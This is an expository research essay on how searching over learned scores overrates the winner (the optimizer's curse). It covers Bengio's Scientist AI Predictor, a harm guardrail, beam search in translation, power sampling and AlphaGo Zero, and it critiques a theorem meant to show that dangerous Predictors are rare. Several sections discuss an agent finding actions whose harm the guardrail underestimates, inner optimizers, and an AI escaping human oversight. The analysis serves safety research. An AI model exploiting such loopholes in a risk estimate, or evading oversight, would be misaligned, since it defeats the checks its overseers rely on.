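If the query involves someone's claim, the set of statements must include the claim itself as something that may be true or false. For example, if a technician wrote that the valve is stuck, the Explainer has to propose "the valve is stuck", and the Predictor has to judge it.

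The two-part machine shows how this differs from maximizing. Suppose the question is whether replacing only the pump will restore the pressure. It will if the pump alone is broken, which has an exact probability of 0.55. Suppose also that the Predictor gives 0.40 to the pump alone and 0.44 to the valve alone, and is exact on the other two hypotheses. The average over many samples is then 0.40, which is 0.15 too low. A system that kept only its top hypothesis would pick the valve and answer 0, which is 0.55 too low.

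Neither effect therefore follows from the averaging as described. By inference, they could still arise from a skewed choice of statements or from a search inside the Predictor.

If the Predictor were exact, a skewed choice of statements would do no harm. By the law of total probability, averaging over the truth values of any set of statements gives the same answer, even if the Explainer chooses later statements in light of earlier truth values. This supports the position of Fornasiere and colleagues, who don't require the hypothesis generator to be neutral and argue that misleading arguments do no harm if a neutral estimator evaluates them.

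An approximate Predictor is different, because its answer depends on which statements it considers, so the Explainer determines which of the Predictor's errors enter the average. Suppose the correct answer is 0.5, and the Predictor gives 0.5 for nine out of ten sets of statements but errs on the tenth and gives 0.95. Choosing sets at random gives an average of 0.545. An Explainer that chose the set that gave the most decisive result would produce 0.95.

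Training could create such a preference. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested training a network to find short explanations that reduce the prediction's uncertainty. A good explanation reduces uncertainty, but so does one that triggers an overconfident error. The surrounding program could cause a similar problem by running the whole procedure several times and keeping one result. If the correct answer is 0.5 and each average comes from ten samples, each either 0 or 1, the highest of ten averages is expected to be about 0.24 too high.

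A search inside the Predictor would be harder to notice. If the network settled on the pump before answering the question about the repair, its direct answer would be close to 1 instead of 0.55. Comparing that answer with the average over the Explainer's statements could partly expose the search. An internal search has nothing left to decide once the system has specified whether the pump and the valve are broken, so the average could differ sharply from the direct answer. The comparison would fail if the Predictor used the same internal search to judge the statements, because the average and the direct answer would then favor the same hypothesis.

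### A guardrail that does maximize

In 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a different use of the posterior, a guardrail that takes a maximum over theories. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts a probability of harm above a set limit. A theory is plausible enough if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

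One test of the guardrail used a simulated game with ten actions, where a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion. The reward rule had only 1,024 possible settings, so the program could track the posterior for all of them. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action because it tended to overestimate the harm. It overestimated because it deliberately relied on the most pessimistic of the plausible theories. The optimizer's curse was not the cause, since the calculation used no learned scores.

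A learned posterior would add score errors to that pessimism. If it overrates a theory that predicts disaster, the guardrail could block even more actions that are harmless. The more dangerous mistake is to underrate the true theory so badly that it no longer qualifies, or to miss it in the search.

An agent that looks for actions the guardrail will accept biases the harm estimate in the opposite direction, because it tends to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. This is the optimizer's curse with a minimum in place of a maximum. The combined system takes the highest harm estimate over theories and then the lowest over actions, so it is a two-level minimax search with a learned evaluator. This comparison is an inference, but Bengio and colleagues list both parts of the problem as open. They suggest sampling at a low temperature to find the cautious theory, and ask how to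 ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

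## What neural networks show when they search for their own most probable output

Machine translation is the closest measured case of a network searching by its own plausibility score. The network assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and a search program looks for the most probable one. Only these probabilities guide the search, and researchers can compare the result with a human translation.

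The network is a sequence model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the source sentence x and the tokens written so far, it returns a probability for every possible next token, including a marker that ends the text. The score of a complete translation y is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x)

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a typical vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Translation programs therefore use a shortcut called beam search.

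### Beam search step by step

Beam search keeps a short list of the best partial translations. The length of the list, n, is the beam width.

1. The program starts with one empty translation, whose score is 0.
2. It extends every unfinished translation on the list with every possible next token and adds the logarithm of that token's probability to the score. Finished translations stay as they are.
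3. It keeps the n translations with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the translation at the top of the list is a finished one, which it returns.

Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.4, or B, with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation, while B has two equally likely ones. A beam of width 1, known as greedy search, keeps B and ends with a translation of probability 0.3. A beam of width 2 keeps both tokens and finds the translation that starts with A, with probability 0.4. A wider beam usually finds translations with higher scores, so it should also find better translations if the scores reflect translation quality.

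### Wider beams and shorter translations

Older statistical translation programs generally produced better translations as the beam widened, though the gains shrank. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, mention beam widths of 100 to 500 for these programs. Most neural programs used 5 or less.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) varied the beam width in neural systems for eight language pairs. In almost every case, translation quality rose to a peak and then fell as the beam widened. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech-to-English to about 30 for English-to-Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Every token adds a negative number to the score, so stopping early avoids many of these deductions.

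A common remedy is to divide the score by the translation's length. This moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases and raised the best quality for five of the eight language pairs. Quality still fell at larger widths.

### The empty translation

Koehn and Knowles couldn't tell what a perfect search would find, because even a wide beam discards nearly all possible translations. Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to search exhaustively. A partial translation's score can only fall as it grows, so once it drops below the score of a finished translation, no continuation can score higher than that translation. Their program started with the score of the beam search result, explored the remaining possibilities one branch at a time, and updated the score to beat whenever it found a better translation. This was too slow for practical use, but it was guaranteed to find the translation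 the network scored highest.

They applied it to 2,169 English sentences and compared the resulting German translations with human ones. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Top-scored translation missed | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

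For about half of the sentences, the network gave its highest score to an empty translation. Beam search produced usable translations only because it failed to find the highest-scoring translation. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed that translation for 53.6% of the sentences.

Long sentences were affected most, and above 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty. Each added token lowers a translation's probability. If each token of a good translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 1,250 at 20 tokens, 1 in 1.6 million at 40, and 1 in 2 billion at 60. The empty translation ranks first unless its probability is even lower. Training does little to push it that low, because such a small error hardly affects the average penalty.

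The share of sentences for which the most probable translation was empty varied between networks. It was 25.8% for a larger, highly optimized network, which suggests that at least part of the problem was score error. The errors mainly affected comparisons between translations of different lengths. On about half of the test sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne limited the exact search to translations as long as the human one. With this limit, exact search reached a BLEU score of 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. A real translation program wouldn't know the right length, but the result shows that a very high score doesn't always mean a bad translation.

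### When the most probable output is unrepresentative

A search for the most probable output can return something strange even if every score is exact. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%, while the chance of 100 heads is less than 1 in 10²². The most probable outcome, called the mode, is therefore very different from what the coin normally produces.

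Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wins a prize only for naming the exact sequence should bet on 100 heads, but the best estimate of the number of heads is 60. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that choosing the most probable translation is likewise the best rule only if any translation that differs from one particular wording has no value.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show that a tiny fraction of bad training examples can make a bad output the most probable one. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten useless texts instead. A perfectly trained network would reproduce these proportions, so each useless text would be more probable than any good abstract if the fraction of bad examples exceeded 8 in 10³⁰. If that fraction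 were one in a trillion, a search for the mode would always return a useless text, whereas sampling from the network would return one only once in a trillion attempts.

With other kinds of noise, the mode is better than a typical sample. If a tenth of the words in the training texts are misspelled at random, a sampled text of 100 words contains ten misspellings on average, but the most probable text contains none, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than misspelled.

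### Blaming the network or the choice of the mode

Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a failure of the network. Eikema and Aziz argued that choosing the most probable translation was at least part of the cause. They trained networks to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence, drawing each token with the probability the network gave it. These samples resembled human translations fairly closely in length, vocabulary and word order. Beam search outputs usually resembled human translations less and tended to be too short.

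The samples also showed that the networks spread their probability thinly over many translations. On sentences similar to the training data, the 1,000 samples covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala texts from other sources, they covered less than 1%. An empty translation appeared for only 3% to 33% of the sentences, usually just once in the 1,000 samples.

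Both explanations can be right. One in a thousand is too high a probability for an empty output when the sentence needs a translation, but it leads to failure every time only if the program searches for the mode and each good translation is less probable than that. Even a perfect network would give each good translation a low probability, because the true distribution is spread over many wordings. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that the mode is a poor basis for judging a network, but not because the mode's probability is tiny. It puts more weight on what makes a particular mode bad.

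Eikema and Aziz tested an alternative called minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the translation that is most similar to the others on average. From S samples y₁ to y_S, it chooses the sample h with the highest value of

(1/S) × Σ u(yₛ, h)

where u measures the similarity of two translations. An empty translation can't win because it resembles none of the others. This rule still takes a maximum over estimates, but each estimate is an average over the samples instead of one probability from the network.

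With 30 samples per sentence, the method scored 26.0 for Nepali and Sinhala on another measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 24.3 for beam search. For German, beam search scored higher, 37.1 to 34.4. A single random sample did worse than either method, averaging 21.8 for Nepali and Sinhala and 23.6 for German. Sampling represents the network's distribution fairly, but one sample is often a mediocre translation.

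### Exact search in a larger language model

Yoshida and colleagues repeated the exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on complete responses. For another 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning "no output".

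When the original model's top response was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. In the two retrained versions, the instructions with empty top responses were mostly open-ended requests. This fits the abstract example, because when a request has many good responses, each has little probability.

A narrow beam often still helps. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that a beam of width 5 gave consistently better translations than sampling in programs based on large language models. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tested translation from English into 124 languages, and about half of them benefited from a beam of width 7. Wider beams remain risky, and in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) they led a multilingual network to produce more text in the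 wrong language. For open-ended writing, sampling is now more common than beam search, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

### Searching over steps of reasoning

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used beam search on reasoning instead of translation. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Each step of the search added a paragraph of reasoning. With a beam of width k, the program wrote k continuations of each of the k partial solutions and kept the best k of these k². It ranked them by the model's own average log probability per token, so texts were not penalized just for being longer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

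| Model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

Compared with width 1, where there is no selection, the models gained nothing from searching by their own scores, and two of them apparently lost accuracy. The losses are uncertain, because the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. When a separately trained evaluator scored the steps instead, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

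Dalal and colleagues explain the results with the optimizer's curse. They assume that one candidate is correct and leads the others by Δ in true quality, and that all the scores have independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates is overrated by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest number of candidates for which they expect search to help:

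n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

This limit is too strict. If Δ equals σ, the limit is between 2 and 3 candidates, but even with 16 candidates the correct one gets the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Equal, independent noise can't make the selected candidate worse on average than a random one. If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, the errors must favor wrong reasoning, for example because fluent but mistaken text gets a high probability.

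Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested how well these probabilities track correctness, using models from three families, six benchmarks and eight methods of generating text. Across different questions, more probable answers were usually correct more often. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness was negative as often as positive, except on a set of mathematics problems, where it was positive on average. A search compares answers to the same question, where probability was least informative. Adjusting a method's settings to raise the probability of its text almost always succeeded, but the answers got worse about as often as they got better.

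### Moderate and extreme sharpening

Power sampling is a middle course between ordinary sampling and searching for the most probable text. It draws each complete text y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to y. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary sampling, and as α grows, the method approaches a search for the most probable text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found that this could greatly improve a language model's answers in mathematics, programming and science. The results nearly matched those of reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them, using only the model's own probabilities and no further training.

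Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, explain when such sharpening helps. Let P be the probability that a sampled text is correct. Its odds, P/(1 − P), are the sum of p(y)^α over the correct texts divided by the same sum over the wrong ones. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to α gives

d/dα log(P / (1 − P)) = δ(α)

where δ(α) is the average log probability of the correct texts minus that of the wrong ones, both under the sharpened distribution. More sharpening helps as long as δ is positive. As α grows without limit, δ approaches the difference between the single most probable correct text and the single most probable wrong one, so in the end only those two texts matter.

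This can make sharpening helpful at first and harmful later. Suppose a model can write ten correct solutions with probability 0.05 each, one wrong solution with probability 0.08, and 420 other wrong solutions with probability 0.001 each.

| Exponent α | Chance of a correct solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 19% |
| 16 | 0.5% |

Moderate sharpening removes the many improbable mistakes. Stronger sharpening favors the one probable mistake over the ten correct solutions, each slightly less probable. Xiao and colleagues found that the best exponent differed widely among 20 mathematics problems. The model already answered one perfectly at α = 2 but did best on another at α = 16.

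In the example, adding up the probabilities of all the solutions that reach the same answer would easily identify the correct one. If each wrong solution reaches a different answer, the correct answer totals 0.50 and each wrong answer at most 0.08. Many programs approximate this by taking a majority vote among several samples. Sharpening to α = 4 raises the correct answer's total to 0.60 but raises the strongest wrong answer's to 0.40, which makes the vote much closer.

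*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared majority votes among eight ordinary language-model samples with votes among eight samples sharpened to α = 4. Sharpening lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In a representative case, the total probability of correct solutions rose, but their lead over the strongest wrong answer shrank.

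### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Search over a network's own estimates can also help a great deal. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used one network that took a position and returned a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. It used both in a form of Monte Carlo tree search, where the move probabilities helped determine which lines of play to explore.

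*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) measured the playing strength of its network with and without search. On the paper's rating scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, it was rated 5,185. The version of AlphaGo that beat the world-class player Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739.

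Unlike the language models, AlphaGo Zero searched using the exact rules of Go, so every position it examined was the true result of the moves leading to it. When a language model searches over reasoning, a step it writes may be false, and everything after that step then builds on the mistake.

Go also has exact final outcomes. Every training game ended with a winner under the rules or with a resignation, and the network learned to predict the winner. The program calibrated its resignations against games played to the end. When the search reached the end of a game, it used the true result instead of an estimate. The translation networks learned from human translations, and their search did not check whether a finished translation was good.

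AlphaGo Zero trained on the results of its own searches. The network learned to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and later searches used the improved network. If the network overrated a position, the search tended to steer games toward it, and training on the lost games lowered the network's estimate. An ordinary translation network gets no such correction, because it never trains on the empty translations that an exact search would find.

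Silver and colleagues also guarded against selecting a new network because of lucky results. Before a network could start generating the training games, it had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network. A network of equal strength would pass only about 2% of the time.

AlphaGo Zero also searched differently. It averaged many estimates for each move and played the move it had explored most, whereas beam search relies on a single score for each text. The ratings measure the combined benefit of searching under all these conditions, but not how much each contributed.

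## Whether training removes the errors that internal search selects

A search inside a network's own layers runs during training as well as afterward, unlike an exact search added to a finished translation network. The internal search's mistakes affect the answers that training scores, so training might remove the optimizer's curse even if nobody knows the search exists.

### How training could correct a search

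The argument has five steps:

1. Training scores only the network's final answer.
2. If that answer relies on the raw score of the hypothesis that won an internal search, it is overconfident on average, because of the optimizer's curse.
3. Overconfident answers raise the training loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so the network learns to shrink the winning score, spread its probability over more hypotheses or search less.
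5. The pressure to change ends only when the answers are right on average.

Overconfidence increases the network's loss. If the winning hypothesis is true 60% of the time but the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the average loss is 0.98 nats. Giving it a probability of 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.67 nats.

The earlier search over 100 candidates, with true values and noise both standard normal, shows what the network would learn. Suppose it reports c times the winning score, and training minimizes the squared error. The winner is worth half its score on average, with a variance of ½ around that, so

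E[(cVₖ − μₖ)²] = (c − ½)² × E[Vₖ²] + ½

Here E[Vₖ²] is about 12.9. The average squared error is 3.7 if the network outputs the raw score (c = 1) and 0.5 if it outputs half the raw score. Training can find the factor of ½ from examples, without the shrinkage formula.

Small networks do learn this kind of correction. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) trained simplified versions of the networks behind language models. Each task contained 20 noisy examples of a linear relationship with ten unknown coefficients, and the network had to predict the value at a new point. When the noise level is known, the best method is ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated coefficients more when the noise is greater. Here the noise level varied between tasks, and the network had to estimate it from the examples. Networks with five or more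 layers matched or beat ridge regression that used a tuned estimate of the noise. The networks didn't choose among candidates, so the experiment supports only the claim that training produces shrinkage.

One restricted type of network in the same study behaved as if every task had the same noise level. Such a network's answers can be about right overall but wrong at each noise level. Suppose the noise in a search over 100 candidates has a standard deviation of 1 in half the training cases and 2 in the other half, and the network can't distinguish them. If it multiplies every winner's score by a single factor, the factor with the lowest squared error is 0.29. The network then reports about 1.0 for low-noise winners, which are worth 1.8, and 1.6 for high-noise winners, which are worth 1.1.

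Training also corrects forecasts more easily than choices. If a network searches internally for the fault in a machine and often picks the wrong one, it can become calibrated just by giving less confident answers. Picking the right fault more often would lower the loss further, but the network may not have the capacity to do it.

The argument is weaker for hypotheses whose truth is never recorded. A simulator supplies the true hypothesis with each data set, so overrating a hypothesis directly raises the loss. The Scientist AI has no record of whether its latent statements are true, so an overrated statement can be detected only if it conflicts with the records or with the Predictor's other answers.

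### When the noise changes

A learned correction can fail when conditions differ from those in training. Suppose the network has learned to halve the winning score, and the noise in its scores then doubles, perhaps because the questions are about an unfamiliar subject. The correct factor is now 0.2. The highest of 100 scores averages 5.6, so the network outputs about 2.8 for a winner that is worth about 1.1. The remaining overestimate of 1.7 is almost as large as the one that training removed.

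| Standard deviation of the noise | Winning score | Reported value (half the score) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.40 | 2.24 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 2.80 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 3.96 | 0.79 |

As the noise increases, the reported value rises while the true value falls. A network could detect that its scores have become more spread out, but the spread alone doesn't show why. If the noise had stayed the same and the true values had become twice as variable, the winning score would also average 5.6, but the winner's true value would average 4.5.

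Lower error in training doesn't guarantee a better correction under other conditions. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained networks on tasks with noise levels of 1 and 3. Their most flexible network had a lower error than a simpler one on those tasks, but did worse than the simpler one at noise levels absent from training.

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, measured this problem in inference networks. In one experiment, they trained networks with standard normal priors and noise to estimate the position of a point in two dimensions from 100 noisy measurements. They then changed either the prior or the noise in the test data. The networks were accurate and well calibrated under the original conditions, but their errors generally grew with the size of the change.

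The effect of a change in the noise depended on the network's design. A network that compressed each data set into two numbers lost little accuracy. One that used four numbers made larger errors, but those numbers also made the change in the data detectable. This was a mild test of shrinkage, because with 100 measurements, doubling the standard deviation of the noise lowers the correct weight only from 0.99 to 0.96.

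In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues simulated human reaction times and made a tenth of the responses unusually slow, which the model didn't allow for. A network and a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler using the same wrong model gave clearly different posteriors, so part of the error came from the network rather than the model. Schmitt and colleagues also warn that users may not notice the error, because such posteriors can look legitimate.

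There are partial remedies. One option in *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on software for amortized inference, is to include outliers in the training simulations, which somewhat reduces accuracy. Another is importance sampling, if the exact likelihood is available. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, use real observations to learn how the simulator differs from reality.

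Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that, for the Scientist AI, learning from a fixed posterior turns generalization into an optimization problem. The posterior already defines a correct answer to every query, including unfamiliar ones, so more computation can bring the Predictor closer to those answers without more data. But like their accuracy result, this argument still assumes that the Predictor gets close to the posterior on the queries it will receive in use.

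### More candidates or more computation

A correct posterior mean is right on average for any number of candidates, as shown earlier, so halving the winning score works as well for a million candidates as for 100. This holds only if the true values and errors follow the same distributions as in training and each candidate has one score.

The network could also have learned to subtract a constant from every winning score. In searches over 100 candidates, the winner is overrated by 1.77 on average, so subtracting 1.77 gives the right average. The squared error is 0.59 with this rule and 0.50 with halving, so training only slightly favors halving, which stays accurate in longer searches.

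| Candidates | Winner's true value | Reported after halving | Reported after subtracting 1.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 (as in training) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

Even halving fails if longer searches reach errors that almost never appeared in training. Suppose one candidate in a million is defective in the same way as before, worth −1 but scored 10 points too high. In training with 10 candidates per search, a defective one appears in about one search in 100,000, so treating it like any other candidate adds only about 0.0003 to the average squared error. A search over a million candidates contains at least one defective candidate 63% of the time, and usually selects one when it does. A correct posterior mean would reflect that a score of 9 almost certainly indicates a defect, but learning this would barely reduce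 the training error.

More steps of computation can cause the same problem. In the earlier example of a theory built piece by piece, each step overrated the theory by about 0.15 nats. A network trained on ten-step theories could learn to subtract 1.5 nats from the total. If it built 20-step theories, it would still overrate them by 1.5 nats. Correcting at every step would avoid this, as long as the later steps were no noisier than the earlier ones.

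### The argument that dangerous errors are rare

The errors that remain after training may not be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors add up to serious harm. They consider a Predictor that operates behind a guardrail and a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight.

Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the log-odds of H with and without its release. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds by a threshold α or more. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. This definition uses probabilities from the exact posterior, so a dangerous Predictor's own estimates miss a risk that is present under the posterior.

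The argument consists of three claims. First, causing H requires many errors that fit together, or very large ones, because the guardrail has to misjudge the danger repeatedly. Second, among Predictors with about the same training loss, very few have errors that fit together in this way. Third, training does not favor those few, because the training objective never rewards a Predictor for how its answers affect the world.

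The main theorem, Theorem 5.26, combines the last two claims. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues sort randomly initialized Predictors into narrow bands by their loss and define R_shell as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall share has the same bound because it is an average over the bands. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

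The theorem is therefore only as strong as the evidence that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. For R_shell, they consider a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to make 100 mistakes about each. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figures are only illustrative.

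Bengio (2025) illustrated the point with Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the same project. If only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, a player who moves at random for 100 turns has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning.

Such calculations count possible systems, and researchers dispute how much one can infer from these counts about what training will produce. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes a pessimistic counting argument, which holds that AI systems are likely to scheme against people because many different goals could lead them to. The theorem partly avoids this objection because it weights Predictors by how likely they are at initialization, and C_bad allows for training favoring some Predictors over others. But a count of possible Predictors therefore can't establish safety without separate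 evidence that C_bad is small.

Bengio and colleagues say that their argument doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They also say that it assumes the guardrail would be safe if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, although even the exact posterior can miss a hazard. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the Scientist AI, says in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the safety case is "not an absolute guarantee".

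The theorem doesn't rule out an inner optimizer with a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors doesn't matter, because errors from either an inner optimizer or ordinary approximation have to form a pattern that keeps the harm possible, and such patterns should be rare at every level of loss. The safety argument therefore relies on this claim of rarity for both kinds of error.

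### One hypothesis behind many answers

The optimizer's curse raises a problem for that claim, because a single overrated hypothesis can produce many errors that fit together, even without a goal. If an internal search settles on such a hypothesis and the Predictor uses it to answer many queries, all of those answers will be wrong in related ways.

Suppose a factory machine has a relief valve that releases excess pressure, and the guardrail checks 100 recommendations for running the machine harder. Withholding a recommendation leaves a 0.1% chance of an accident. Following it also carries a 0.1% chance if the valve works, but a 10% chance if the valve is stuck. The guardrail's threshold α is 1. The first row of the table uses the exact posterior, and the other two use a Predictor that assigns too high a probability to the valve working.

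| Probability that the valve works | Estimated chance of an accident | Increase in log-odds | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (exact) | 2.08% | 3.05 | withhold |
| 0.99 | 0.20% | 0.69 | release |
| 0.999 | 0.11% | 0.09 | release |

The guardrail makes the same mistake on all 100 recommendations. If each check independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all 100 failing would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. But if every check depends on the valve, and the Predictor has a 1% chance of misjudging the valve this badly, the chance of all 100 failing is 1%.

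Training would penalize the error, but perhaps not by much. If the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.99 to the valve working, the extra loss is 0.43 nats on a direct question about the valve and 0.03 nats on each accident forecast. If one training query in a thousand is such a forecast, they raise the average loss by only 0.00003 nats. The Predictor could therefore be in almost the same loss band as one without the error.

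This kind of error is an honest but coordinated mistake, so neither the stated exclusion nor the usual reason for expecting rarity applies to it. If it caused enough harm, the Predictor would meet the definition of dangerous, and the theorem would formally cover it. But the calculation with 10,000 mistakes assumes they are independent, so it can't be used to estimate how common this kind of error is. In the chatbot example, one overrated hypothesis, that a certain style of conversation is harmless, could affect all 10,000 judgments.

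Shared hypotheses could also make C_bad large. Suppose dangerous Predictors make up only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of each band at initialization, when the networks haven't yet learned any hypotheses to share. If one trained Predictor in a million has a dangerous shared error, C_bad must be at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁴. Training could have this effect without any signal toward harm, just by favoring networks that reuse hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor such networks, because using one representation of a fact in many contexts explains the data efficiently.

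A more detailed version of the theorem, in an appendix, allows for something similar. In that version, dangerous Predictors are rare because a Predictor can deviate from the posterior in enormously many ways, and few combinations of these deviations lead to harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous Predictors can become much more common if the harmful deviations lie in directions where Predictors vary widely with little increase in loss. A change in one widely used hypothesis could be such a direction, but nobody has measured whether it is.

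A statement that many answers share could also change its meaning during training. In the Predictor's answers, "the valve works" might come to mean something slightly different, such as that the last inspection found no fault. When asked after his 2025 talk which part of the project might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift and said he couldn't completely rule it out.

### Replies, margins and abstention

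The best reply available from the 2026 paper is that a shared error is dangerous only if it lowers the harm estimates for the queries that lead to H, and does so for as long as the harm takes to develop. An overrated hypothesis might instead make the Predictor overestimate harm, and the guardrail would then withhold more answers. A plan to escape human oversight would depend on many different facts, so one wrong hypothesis would probably not be enough. The reply is less convincing for harms that depend on a single fact, such as the condition of a valve.

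Bengio and colleagues also require the training objective to give a minimum total weight to queries about harm. An error shared by many of those queries then raises the loss on each of them, giving training more opportunities to correct it. They also expect a systematic error to conflict with paraphrases and logical consequences of the statements it affects. These checks work well against an isolated mistake, but an overrated hypothesis can be consistent with all its own consequences, and then only evidence against the hypothesis would expose it.

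Another defense is to keep several hypotheses. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a Bayesian system can reject an action that is dangerous under only some plausible interpretations of its instructions. With the exact posterior, the 20% chance of a stuck valve is enough to block every recommendation. But this defense works only if the Predictor gives the dangerous hypothesis enough weight, and an internal search for a single best hypothesis tends to remove that weight.

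If the Predictor's probability is always within δ of the posterior, the guardrail can stay safe by making its threshold stricter by δ. In the valve example, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 would block the recommendations when the Predictor gives the working valve a probability of 0.99, but not when it gives 0.999. Blocking them in the 0.999 case would require a threshold below about 0.09, which would also block many harmless answers. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that the error bound holds for every query, only that exceptions are rare. Many of those exceptions can still occur in the same series of decisions if the decisions share a hypothesis.

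Another recommendation is to withhold answers when uncertainty is high. This works if the Predictor's uncertainty estimate is accurate, but an overrated hypothesis makes that estimate too low. One proposed improvement is to estimate the error in the Predictor's risk forecasts separately and make the guardrail stricter when the forecasts are unreliable. To catch a shared error, the separate estimate would have to be independent of the overrated hypothesis.

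No one has yet proved that R_shell and C_bad are small for errors of this kind. Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from independent random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though finding none wouldn't prove it. The same experiment could measure how often a Predictor's errors on different safety queries come from one hypothesis.
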